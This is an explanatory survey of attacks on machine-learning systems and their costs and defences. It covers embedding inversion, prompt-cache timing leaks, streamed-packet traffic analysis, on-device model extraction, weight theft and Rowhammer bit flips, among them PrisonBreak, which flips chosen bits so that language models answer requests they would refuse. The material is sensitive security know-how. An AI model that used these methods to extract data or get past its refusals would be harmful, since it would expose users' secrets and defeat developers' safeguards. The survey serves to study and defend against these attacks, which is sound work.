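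Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can often recover a text from its embedding. Their method, Vec2Text, trains one model to guess the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding service and gets back the guess's embedding. A second model compares this with the stolen embedding and revises the guess, and the process repeats. The attacker needs ordinary access to the service, but not its weights. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

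*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Langerak and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and recovered some hard passwords, even though these have little meaning for an embedding to capture. But the method was sensitive to text length and easily lost accuracy.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial services, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. The rates for Mistral's service were 18.5% and 31.6%. Health questions may have been easier to recover because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The health texts were not medical records, so the figures are weak evidence of how exposed a hospital's files would be.

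These rates are well below 92%, but the newer tests used different texts and at most five rounds of correction, so they don't show that newer services are safer. Training the two models for each commercial service took about 61 hours on five GPUs, and an attacker who had stolen a valuable database could probably afford that.

### What logits reveal about an image

Logits, the model's next-token scores, also contain information about the input. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, an earlier attack used them to recover 25% of the 479 short prompts exactly. The Apple study *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how much logits reveal about things the user never asked about. The researchers showed images to three models that accept images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They then trained probes,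 simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the image from the model's internal values or logits.

The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two rows are for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the last is for ordinary photographs.

| Property | Guessing | Activations, best layer | Several hundred logits | Top 20 logits for each answer | Two logits, mainly "Yes" and "No" |
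|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 85% | 85% | 48% | 14% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 89% | 87% | 67% | 56% |
| Whether a person is present, when the question was about something else | 50% | 94% | 92% | 58% | 50% |

The probes predicted the object's colour and size better than chance even when the question didn't mention them, though these properties were easier to predict when it did. Probes given several hundred logits did almost as well as those given activations. With 20 logits, the typical API limit, the probe for people did only slightly better than chance. The risk is greater on a company's own server, since vLLM can return any number of logits.

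A successful probe shows that information is present in a form a simple classifier can read, but not that the model used it to choose its answer. Failure doesn't rule out that the information is present, because a more powerful classifier might find it. A probe detects only the property it was trained for, and needs labelled examples. In this study, 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000.

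A user who uploads their own photograph learns nothing from such a probe, because they can already see it. The leak matters more when an application adds an image that the user isn't meant to see, or when a company shares logits with someone who doesn't have the image.

### Adding noise

Noise protects activations poorly, because the remaining layers depend on accurate values as much as the attacker does. Dong and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors of Llama 3 8B. At one noise level, the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell below 40%, but their trained decoder worked almost as well as it did without noise. More noise stopped the decoder but also made the model's answers no better than guesses. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits barely affected the decoder. Their search method was much more fragile and failed at even the lowest level of one kind of noise added to the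 activations.

Noise is more promising for stored embeddings, which only have to preserve which texts are similar. Seputis and colleagues found that adding noise or rounding each number to 8 bits made the text harder to recover, and the rounded embeddings still worked well for searching. But they used inversion models trained on unaltered embeddings, and an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better.

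### Encrypting caches

Luo and colleagues measured how protecting caches affects speed and accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. AES encryption added about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte of cache, which itself took 3.4 seconds to compute. They used an unoptimized program, so a production system could probably encrypt faster. Adding noise took only 0.005 seconds per gigabyte but cut the MMLU score from 67% to 28%. In a smaller Llama model, the same noise setting left prompts almost completely recoverable.

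The paper's own defense, KV-Cloak, disguises each block of the cache by shuffling its tokens, adding a secret mask and multiplying by secret matrices. The server reverses the multiplication and removes the mask before using the block. In the paper's tests, KV-Cloak added 0.015 seconds per gigabyte, left accuracy unchanged and reduced recovered prompts to noise in every attack.

KV-Cloak's security is less certain than that of AES. Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the secret matrices, but by their formula, an attack on blocks of 16 tokens would take only about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which a large computing cluster could manage. Trying every 128-bit AES key would take about 3 × 10³⁸ steps. Blocks of 64 tokens, which they also tested, would put the attack on KV-Cloak far out of reach. KV-Cloak also needs somewhere safe to keep its secret matrices and doesn't yet support caches stored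 as integers.

### Computing on hidden data

Encryption protects a cache in storage or in transit, but the server must decrypt it to use it. Cryptographic private inference lets servers compute an answer without exposing the input to them. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, while secret sharing splits each number into random-looking parts and gives them to servers whose operators have agreed not to combine them.

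Suppose a phone splits the number 7 into 12 and −5 and sends one part to each of two servers. To multiply the hidden number by a weight of 3, the servers compute 36 and −15 separately, and the phone adds these to get 21. ReLU is harder because applying it to each part separately gives 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 7. The servers have to exchange extra messages to get the right result without revealing the number, and language models contain nonlinear steps like this in every layer.

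Luo and colleagues consider homomorphic encryption too slow for caches, and Dong and colleagues say that current versions require too much computation to be deployed to protect activations. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses and found that customers can't use any of the cryptographic or hardware methods of protecting data from the provider without the provider's cooperation. The online shop can remove names and order numbers from its customers' questions before sending them, but it can't make the provider's servers compute on encrypted text.

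## Timing, network traffic and hardware signals

Encryption hides what a computer stores and sends, but not how long the computer takes, how large its messages are or how much power it draws. Someone who never sees a model's inputs, outputs or internal values can sometimes work out secrets from these measurements. Security researchers call these unintended signals side channels. Many side channels exist because engineers made a service faster or more pleasant to use.

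| Feature | What an outsider can measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache shared by customers | A quicker response | That someone else recently sent the same opening text |
| Answers sent a few tokens at a time | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | The topic, and sometimes the wording |
| A small model drafting tokens for a large one | How many tokens arrive together | Which of several known questions the user asked |
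| Generation that stops when the answer is complete | Total response time | The answer's length |
| Arithmetic on a chip | Power use, radio emissions or memory traffic | The architecture, and sometimes the weights |

### Response times and shared caches

When a server reuses the stored keys and values for the beginning of a prompt, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, a customer who gets a quick response can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

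Response times vary, so one measurement is weak evidence. Suppose the first token takes 200 milliseconds on average when the server has stored the prompt and 230 when it hasn't, with a standard deviation of 30 in both cases. If the times follow a normal distribution, an attacker who guesses "stored" whenever the time is under 215 milliseconds will be right 69% of the time. Averaging nine measurements cuts the standard deviation to 10 milliseconds and raises the attacker's accuracy to 93%. With 25 measurements, accuracy exceeds 99%.

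Real attackers can't always repeat a measurement, because testing a prompt puts it in the cache. Later responses to that prompt will be fast whether or not anyone else sent it. The attacker can flood the server with unrelated requests until the server discards the entry, but this is likely to remove the victim's entry too. Repetition therefore works best against text that the victim keeps sending, such as a system prompt.

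Other customers' requests also make the timing difference harder to detect. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) timed pairs of requests, one stored and one not, on a working server with an 8-billion-parameter model. With only the server's ordinary traffic, the stored request was faster in 69.5% of pairs, so a majority vote over nine pairs would be right 89.5% of the time. When extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, those figures fell to 52.5% and 56.2%, barely better than guessing. Extra load also weakened the signal on a second system with two GPUs, but tests with a different serving program were inconclusive. Attacks that work on a quiet laboratory server may therefore do much worse on a busy one.

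### Which providers shared their caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another account and compared the response times with those for new prompts. The letters were random, so nobody else could plausibly have sent the same text.

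Researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, which matched both companies' documentation.

Gu and colleagues also inferred from the test that each token's activations in OpenAI's embedding model do not depend on later tokens, a design OpenAI had not made public. A server can reuse its computation for the beginning of a prompt when the ending changes only if the model has this design.

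After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers changed their services or documentation, and some stopped sharing caches between organizations. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* now describes each cache for Claude models as unique to one customer project.

A service that forwards customers' requests to many providers can undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no sharing between accounts that used Groq, Fireworks or OpenAI directly, but it did find sharing between accounts that went through OpenRouter, one such service, with OpenRouter's default credentials. This is probably because the provider sees all these requests as coming from one customer. Through OpenRouter, every cross-account response from Groq that reported a count of cached tokens showed a match, so an attacker could detect sharing without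 timing the responses. For OpenAI, 4.8% of cross-account requests showed a match.

### Reconstructing a prompt from the cache

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins could try to recover the rest by testing possible next tokens and keeping the one that gets the quickest response. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, called PromptPeek.

The large number of candidate tokens makes false alarms a problem. Abu Bakar cites a detector from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) that recognized 99% of stored prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would flag about 96 wrong tokens for each right one. An attacker can reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.3 by using a language model to pick the 100 most likely continuations, but this fails when the next token is not among them.

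Gu and colleagues could not carry out a practical extraction because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token makes every later guess fail. They also considered the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* unlikely to threaten real services, because it ran without network delays, required clearing the cache and took more than 200 measurements per token.

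*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for three attacks, including PromptPeek. Abu Bakar reports that another of the three, InputSnatch, recovered only 62% of inputs exactly in a medical test. Complete success probably depends on favourable conditions. PromptPeek, for example, recovered shorter stretches of text once more than about 200 people were using the server, because the server discarded old cache entries sooner. The most plausible target is a form whose wording is known except for one private entry, such as a diagnosis, because the attacker has few possibilities to test.

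### Packet sizes in encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Standard web encryption hides the text but not its length, because it adds a fixed overhead to each packet. If the overhead is 100 bytes, packets of 102, 109 and 103 bytes contain 2, 9 and 3 bytes of text.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare then began adding text of random length to each streamed token.

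In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that a network observer can often recognize a topic without reconstructing any text, even when a provider sends several tokens together. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering questions from the sizes of the packets in each answer and the intervals between them, and held out 20 of the wordings for testing.

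An observer looking for a rare topic needs high precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the observer flags. McDonald and Bar Or projected both for a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100% precision at a recall of 5% to 20%. At 50% recall, the projected precision was still 100% for eight models, but at most 10.5% for the others.

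These projections deserve caution, as McDonald and Bar Or say, because the data can't establish such a low false-alarm rate. Even if a classifier had flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could have been about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. At 20% recall, precision would then be only about 7%. The study shows that the topic affects the traffic, but an observer on a real network might wrongly accuse many more people than the projections suggest.

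### The padding that providers added

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" to its streamed responses, containing random text of varying length. Microsoft Azure copied this, and Mistral added a similar field named "p". Several other providers declined to act or never replied.

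In a test on Azure's GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The score averages precision over all levels of recall, on data in which the target topic was far more common than it would be on a real network. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That is plausible, because a small drop in this score can mean a large loss of precision when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model without padding, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall, though still 100% at 5% recall.

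Later research suggests that traffic reveals more than the topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Using only the encrypted traffic, a classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the prompt's category, out of six, 76.7% of the time. In a separate test with teams of AI agents, it identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

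Those figures come from an easier problem than real surveillance. The researchers ran the models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a list it had trained on. The 60,000 exchanges also came from only 60 prompts, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize particular prompts.

Padding can't hide how long an answer takes, and that time depends on the number of tokens in the answer. Translations into one language may need more tokens on average than translations into another, so an observer can guess the target language from the total time. *Time Will Tell* (2024) points out that this signal comes from the way language models generate text, so a provider can't remove it by switching off an optimization.

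### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by drafting several tokens with a faster method, often a smaller model. The large model checks the draft in one forward pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Predictable phrases therefore come out several tokens at a time, and surprising words one at a time. If the server sends each group as soon as it is ready, someone watching the network can tell from the packet sizes where the draft was right.

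Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether an observer could use this pattern to identify which of 50 known medical questions was asked. They recorded up to 30 answers to each question and trained a classifier on the pattern. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with four drafting methods; guessing would be right 2% of the time. Temperature controls how random the answers are.

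| Drafting method | Known wording, temperature 0.3 | Known wording, temperature 1.0 | Rephrased questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST, which looks up stored text | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD, which uses a smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE, which reuses earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE, which drafts from the model's internal values | 77.6% | 24.0% | No result reported |

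Rephrasing the questions made the attack much less effective, so the high figures apply mainly to services where users choose from fixed questions. An observer who doesn't know the exact wording may still learn something about the topic. When the researchers trained the classifier on questions from outside the test set about 50 common diseases, it predicted a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

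Attacks based on packet sizes were much more accurate than those based on timing. The EAGLE test used a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. At temperature 0.3, a timing-based attack was right 14.4% of the time, and only 6.4% when the researchers simulated a heavily loaded server. The size-based attack stayed at 77.6% because network delays don't change packet sizes. Padding every token to the same length wouldn't stop it, since a packet with three tokens would still be larger than a packet with one.

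A user can exploit the drafts too. REST takes its drafts from a store of text, so any group of tokens that arrives together must occur in that store. Wei and colleagues prompted the model for three hours and extracted about 200,000 different sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. A provider that drafts from private customer data would risk exposing it.

### Power, emissions and memory

An attacker close to a chip can learn about its arithmetic by measuring its power use. Many chips use slightly more power when they handle numbers with more 1s in binary. Suppose an attacker knows that a chip multiplies an input by a secret weight, which is either 2 or 7. With inputs of 3 and 4, a weight of 2 gives 6 and 8, or 110 and 1000 in binary, so the number of 1s falls from two to one. A weight of 7 gives 21 and 28, or 10101 and 11100, which both have three 1s. A drop in power between the two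 inputs therefore suggests that the weight is 2. A small antenna near the chip can pick up a similar signal from its electromagnetic emissions.

Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker needs many recordings, called traces. Qaiss and colleagues needed at least 150,000 traces even in a noise-free simulation. That is still far fewer than the billions of queries in the attack from labels alone, although the networks differed. The difference is consistent with Potluri and Koushanfar's argument in *SoK*, a review of hardware attacks, that measuring a chip is far more powerful than querying a model because it exposes values between the layers.

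Memory traffic can reveal a network's architecture. Suppose a network takes 1,000 inputs, stores each weight in one byte and connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. If the chip reads 500,000 bytes of weights and then 100,000, the first layer must have 500 units and the second 200, ignoring bias terms. Encrypting the weights wouldn't hide how many bytes the chip reads.

If the system doesn't erase GPU memory when one program finishes, the next program may be able to read leftover data, which could include activations or parts of the weights. The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU but doesn't need to be physically near it. Erasing the memory between programs prevents this leak.

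Most of the other attacks are much easier on small devices than in a data centre. Measuring power use or emissions normally requires probes, an oscilloscope and physical access to the chip. The owner of a fitness tracker has that access, but a cloud customer doesn't. Small devices also tend to do one calculation after another, which makes the signals easier to separate, while a data-centre accelerator does thousands at once. If 10,000 similar calculations contribute equally to the variation in power use, each accounts for one ten-thousandth of it, so isolating one would take roughly 10,000 times as many traces.

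Researchers have concentrated on chips that calculate serially, which are easier to attack. These chips were involved in 64% of the attack and defense studies in Potluri and Koushanfar's review, although accelerators that calculate in parallel dominate commercial products. Some of the attacks also assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. These results are good evidence that the owner of a small device can extract a simple model from it, but weak evidence about a large language model on a provider's GPUs.

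### What protection costs

Making every response take the same time would give the most complete protection, but every user would then wait as long as the slowest answer takes. If answers took 8 seconds on average and 40 at most, the average wait would be five times as long. Providers therefore use partial protections, and researchers have measured the overhead of several.

| Measure | Effect on the attack | Cost |
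|---|---|---|
| Separate caches for each customer | Stops one customer from detecting another's prompts | About 45% longer median wait for the first token with a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes per packet | LADE and BiLD: close to guessing; REST: 100% to 27% | 5 to 8 times as much data, before packet overhead |
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Reduces accuracy to guessing | 230 times as much data, before packet overhead |
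| Sending the tokens from 20 steps together | LADE: 65% to 9%; REST: 100% to 52% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | GPT-4o mini's topic score: 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times as much traffic |

An answer sent in 1,000 packets would total only about a megabyte, less than many photographs, despite the figure of 230. That seems acceptable for sensitive uses such as a medical chatbot. However, the number of packets remains visible and reveals the approximate length of the answer. Users who worry about their network can choose a service that sends the whole answer at once, or use a VPN, which hides their traffic from the local network but not from the VPN's operator.

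Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow a service down. Gu and colleagues expected little loss, because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Yan and Zhang (2026) got the 45% figure in *Mirage* by testing traffic in which customers did share such beginnings. The slowdown therefore depends on the service. The online shop's requests all come from one account, so it would keep the benefit of caching its system prompt.

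Yan and Zhang propose Mirage, a system that keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on response times. Mirage counts how many different continuations customers try after the same sensitive text. Once the count passes a limit, it delays answers so that they take as long as they would without the cache. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay, and Mirage achieved up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. In tests on three model families, it reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of guessing.

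Mirage doesn't hide the first few guesses, so it protects a long secret better than a yes-or-no fact. Honest customers who use the same text also get slower answers during an attack. The researchers ran their tests on their own servers, which is common in this field. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defenses on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

Separating accounts also doesn't protect the shop's customers from one another, since their questions all reach the provider through the shop's account. In principle, one customer could time the chatbot's replies to check whether another had just asked a particular question. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes mixing a user-specific secret value into the labels the server uses to find cache entries, so that one user's request can't match another's. If the shop's provider applied a different value for each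 customer only after the system prompt, customers could still share the cached system prompt while their questions stayed separate.

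## The weights: who can copy them and who can change them

Anyone who has a network's weights and architecture can run it on their own machines, without the developer's filters, usage limits or logs. They can then compute exact gradients undetected, instead of estimating them from queries.

Anyone who has a copy can also retrain it until it stops refusing certain requests. The developer can't repair or recall that copy.

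*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

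A stolen copy of the weights doesn't include system prompts, customers' conversations or KV caches, which are stored elsewhere, and it doesn't receive the developer's later improvements.

### File sizes and outgoing data

The size of a weight file in bytes is roughly

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a memory stick. RAND says the largest models take up terabytes, and argues that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

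Text takes up much less space than weights. At about four bytes per token, a service that produces 25 billion tokens a day sends out only 100 GB of text a day. Its operator could cap outgoing data near that level. The table shows how long a thief would need to get a model out if they could use the whole allowance.

| Weights | Size at 16 bits | Time at 100 GB a day | Size at 4 bits | Time at 100 GB a day |
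|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.4 hours | 3.5 GB | 50 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 34 hours | 35 GB | 8.4 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 20 days | 500 GB | 5 days |

A cap therefore gives the operator of a very large model days or weeks to notice a theft, but gives the operator of a small one much less time. Thieves can also compress a model much further if they accept a worse copy. Notebookcheck reports that the company PrismML shrank Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 27B from 54 GB to 3.9 GB by storing most weights in about one bit. PrismML says this version keeps 90% of the original's performance.

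A cap on outgoing data can't protect secrets that a person can memorize. RAND's 2024 report points out that an engineer could remember an architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the point to training methods and other know-how, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation.

### Models in apps and devices

The easiest way to get weights is to download an open-weight model, which is lawful. Some developers also put models on their customers' devices even though they would rather keep the weights private. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, for example, describes running its small Gemini Nano model inside the Chrome browser.

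*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker might try to copy the model in a health app. The attacker first unpacks the app and looks for the model file. If the developer has encrypted it, the attacker runs the app and searches the phone's memory, since the app has to decrypt the model before using it. If the model runs inside protected hardware, the attacker can watch the data that passes between that hardware and the rest of the phone. As a last resort, the attacker can query the model and train a copy on its answers.

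The first step is often enough. Nayan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 16,500 Android apps that found 211 deep-learning models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of them, making the files hard to interpret, and encrypted 19.2%. A later survey of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models had no protection, depending on the store. One model appeared in more than 80 apps, so extracting a single model can expose many products.

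Protection often fails, too. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, reports that Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected. They could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, though this figure rests on only a few dozen apps. However, in a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking app models, an earlier method of extracting encrypted models from memory failed on nearly half of them. One difficulty is that developers write their own decryption functions, so there is no complete list of places to look.

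An attacker may not need to understand the model file. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, describes DeMistify, a tool that reuses an app's own code to run its model. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%).

More elaborate attacks have a weaker record. Nayan and colleagues listed 25 published extraction attacks and could reproduce eight. They reproduced three of the four that take models from app files or memory, but only two of the 14 that rely on signals such as timing, power use or memory traffic. Most of the others had no public code, so outsiders can't easily check whether they work. According to the review, many of the advanced techniques work on a test bench but fail on real apps.

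In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), researchers extracted the model from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images, and showed how to get around the detection. An attacker who targets a filter like this mainly wants to learn which inputs it misses, so the model's commercial value matters little. A developer who ships such a model should expect some users to study it with white-box access.

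### Theft from a provider

Weights on a provider's servers are much harder to reach, but the provider has more than computer intrusions to worry about. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 attack routes in nine categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting a software flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
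| Undermining the access control system | Finding a flaw in the software that checks identities |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping on a connection |
| Unauthorized physical access | Plugging a malicious device into a computer |
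| Supply chain attacks | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The serving software is an attractive target because it has to read the weights. If a flaw lets an attacker run code inside it, that code can read the weights too. RAND considers the possibility that a prompt could trigger such code. It suggests giving staff and programs interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them, since few tasks require free access to the full file.

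The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer intrusions and attackers with modest resources. They disagreed much more about what the best-funded states can do, particularly with side channels and large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. They generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. An employee may already have access that an outsider would need several successful attacks to get.

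RAND defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. Attackers weaker than those level 4 is meant to stop probably can't use eight of the 38 routes. The feasibility scores assume a typical technology company with only basic security, so they may overstate the danger to a well-protected laboratory.

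Two later documents build on this framework. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, turns level 5 into a first set of requirements for AI data centres. RAND's July 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights and says these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people. The report also suggests that most leading developers may already meet the requirements of the lower levels.

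The documented leaks of large language models happened after developers had shared the weights. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as a leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

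No outsider is publicly known to have copied the complete weights of a leading closed model from its developer's servers. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew about had never become public.

### Encryption and trusted hardware

Encryption protects a weight file if someone steals the disk or backup that holds it. As with caches, though, an intruder who controls a computer while it is using the weights can read the decrypted copy from memory.

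A trusted execution environment is hardware that keeps a program's memory hidden from the rest of the machine, including its owner and operating system. A developer could use one to run a private model in someone else's data centre. The process has three steps:

1. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a secret key built into the hardware. This report is called an attestation.
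2. The developer checks the attestation and, if it is valid, sends the key that decrypts the weights.
3. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and encrypts data that it writes to ordinary memory.

How much this protection slows a model depends on the device. Wang et al. (2026) studied language models on phones, where the protected area normally has little memory. Before loading a model, the phone has to take a large unbroken block of memory from the ordinary system, which is slow. It then has to read and decrypt the file. If it decrypted 1 GB per second, a 3.5 GB model would take at least 3.5 seconds to load. In a data centre, a model can stay loaded for days, so loading time matters less. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 accelerator and found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 10%. Most of the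 delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU.

Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat this protection. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which uses less than $1,000 of equipment to record data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. The data is encrypted, but on the chips they attacked, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeated values. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some of the keys that sign attestations.

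An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and the developer may then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on the processor's attestation. In Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, researchers redirected data by placing a $50 device between the processor and an older type of memory.

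Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. Trusted hardware is still useful against a remote intruder or another cloud customer, who can't attach anything to the memory. It gives much less assurance against the building's owner, although it is often sold for that purpose.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can damage a model without permission to write to its weights. Computer memory stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row many times in quick succession, which can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Memory chips refresh every row many times a second to restore the charge, so the attacker has to flip a bit before the next refresh.

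Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. They found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but one flip in the right place was enough to ruin an image classifier.

The damage depends on which bit changes. A common 16-bit format, FP16, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the number is

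± (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes only about 0.5005.

The three-weight network from earlier computes y = 2 × ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂), which gives 2 for the input (1, 2). The table shows what happens when one bit of the weight 0.5 changes.

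| Bit that flips | New weight | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 |
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.5005 | 2.001 |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 | 65,537 |

The last output is larger than any number FP16 can store. In a large network, a value like this can outweigh everything else the layer computes and spread through all the later layers. The same flip has an even larger effect in bfloat16, a format common in language models, where it turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

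On a real graphics card, flipping the first exponent bit of a weight cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier from 80% to below 0.1%. Flipping bits in the fraction changed the accuracy of the five tested models by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attackers couldn't choose exactly which weight they hit, but the most damaging of eight attempts at different positions destroyed nearly all the models' accuracy on average.

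Large language models have many more weights, and random errors often do little harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a language model with 125 million parameters and 8-bit integer weights. The model's predictions collapsed in 26 of 500 trials (5%) and stayed close to normal in most of the others. The researchers traced some of the collapses to a single bit.

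An attacker who chooses which bit to flip can do much more damage. *SBFA* (2025) uses gradients to search for the most damaging bit and reduces language models to near-random scores on the MMLU knowledge test with one flip. It keeps the changed weight within the normal range for its layer, which makes the change harder to detect than one that produces impossible values. It also works on models with integer weights. The search needs white-box access, so a service running a public open-weight model is an easier target than one whose weights are secret. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) used at most 25 chosen flips to make language models answer requests they would normally refuse.

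All these bit flips change the copy of the weights in memory, not the file on disk. Reloading the model undoes them, but checking the file would not detect them.

### From changing weights to reading them

Later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach* (2026), by Lin, Yan and colleagues, a flipped bit let an ordinary program edit its own page table and then read or write any part of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights and to change one instruction in Nvidia's math software, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers to about 0.1% without changing their weights. Finally, they took control of the whole computer.

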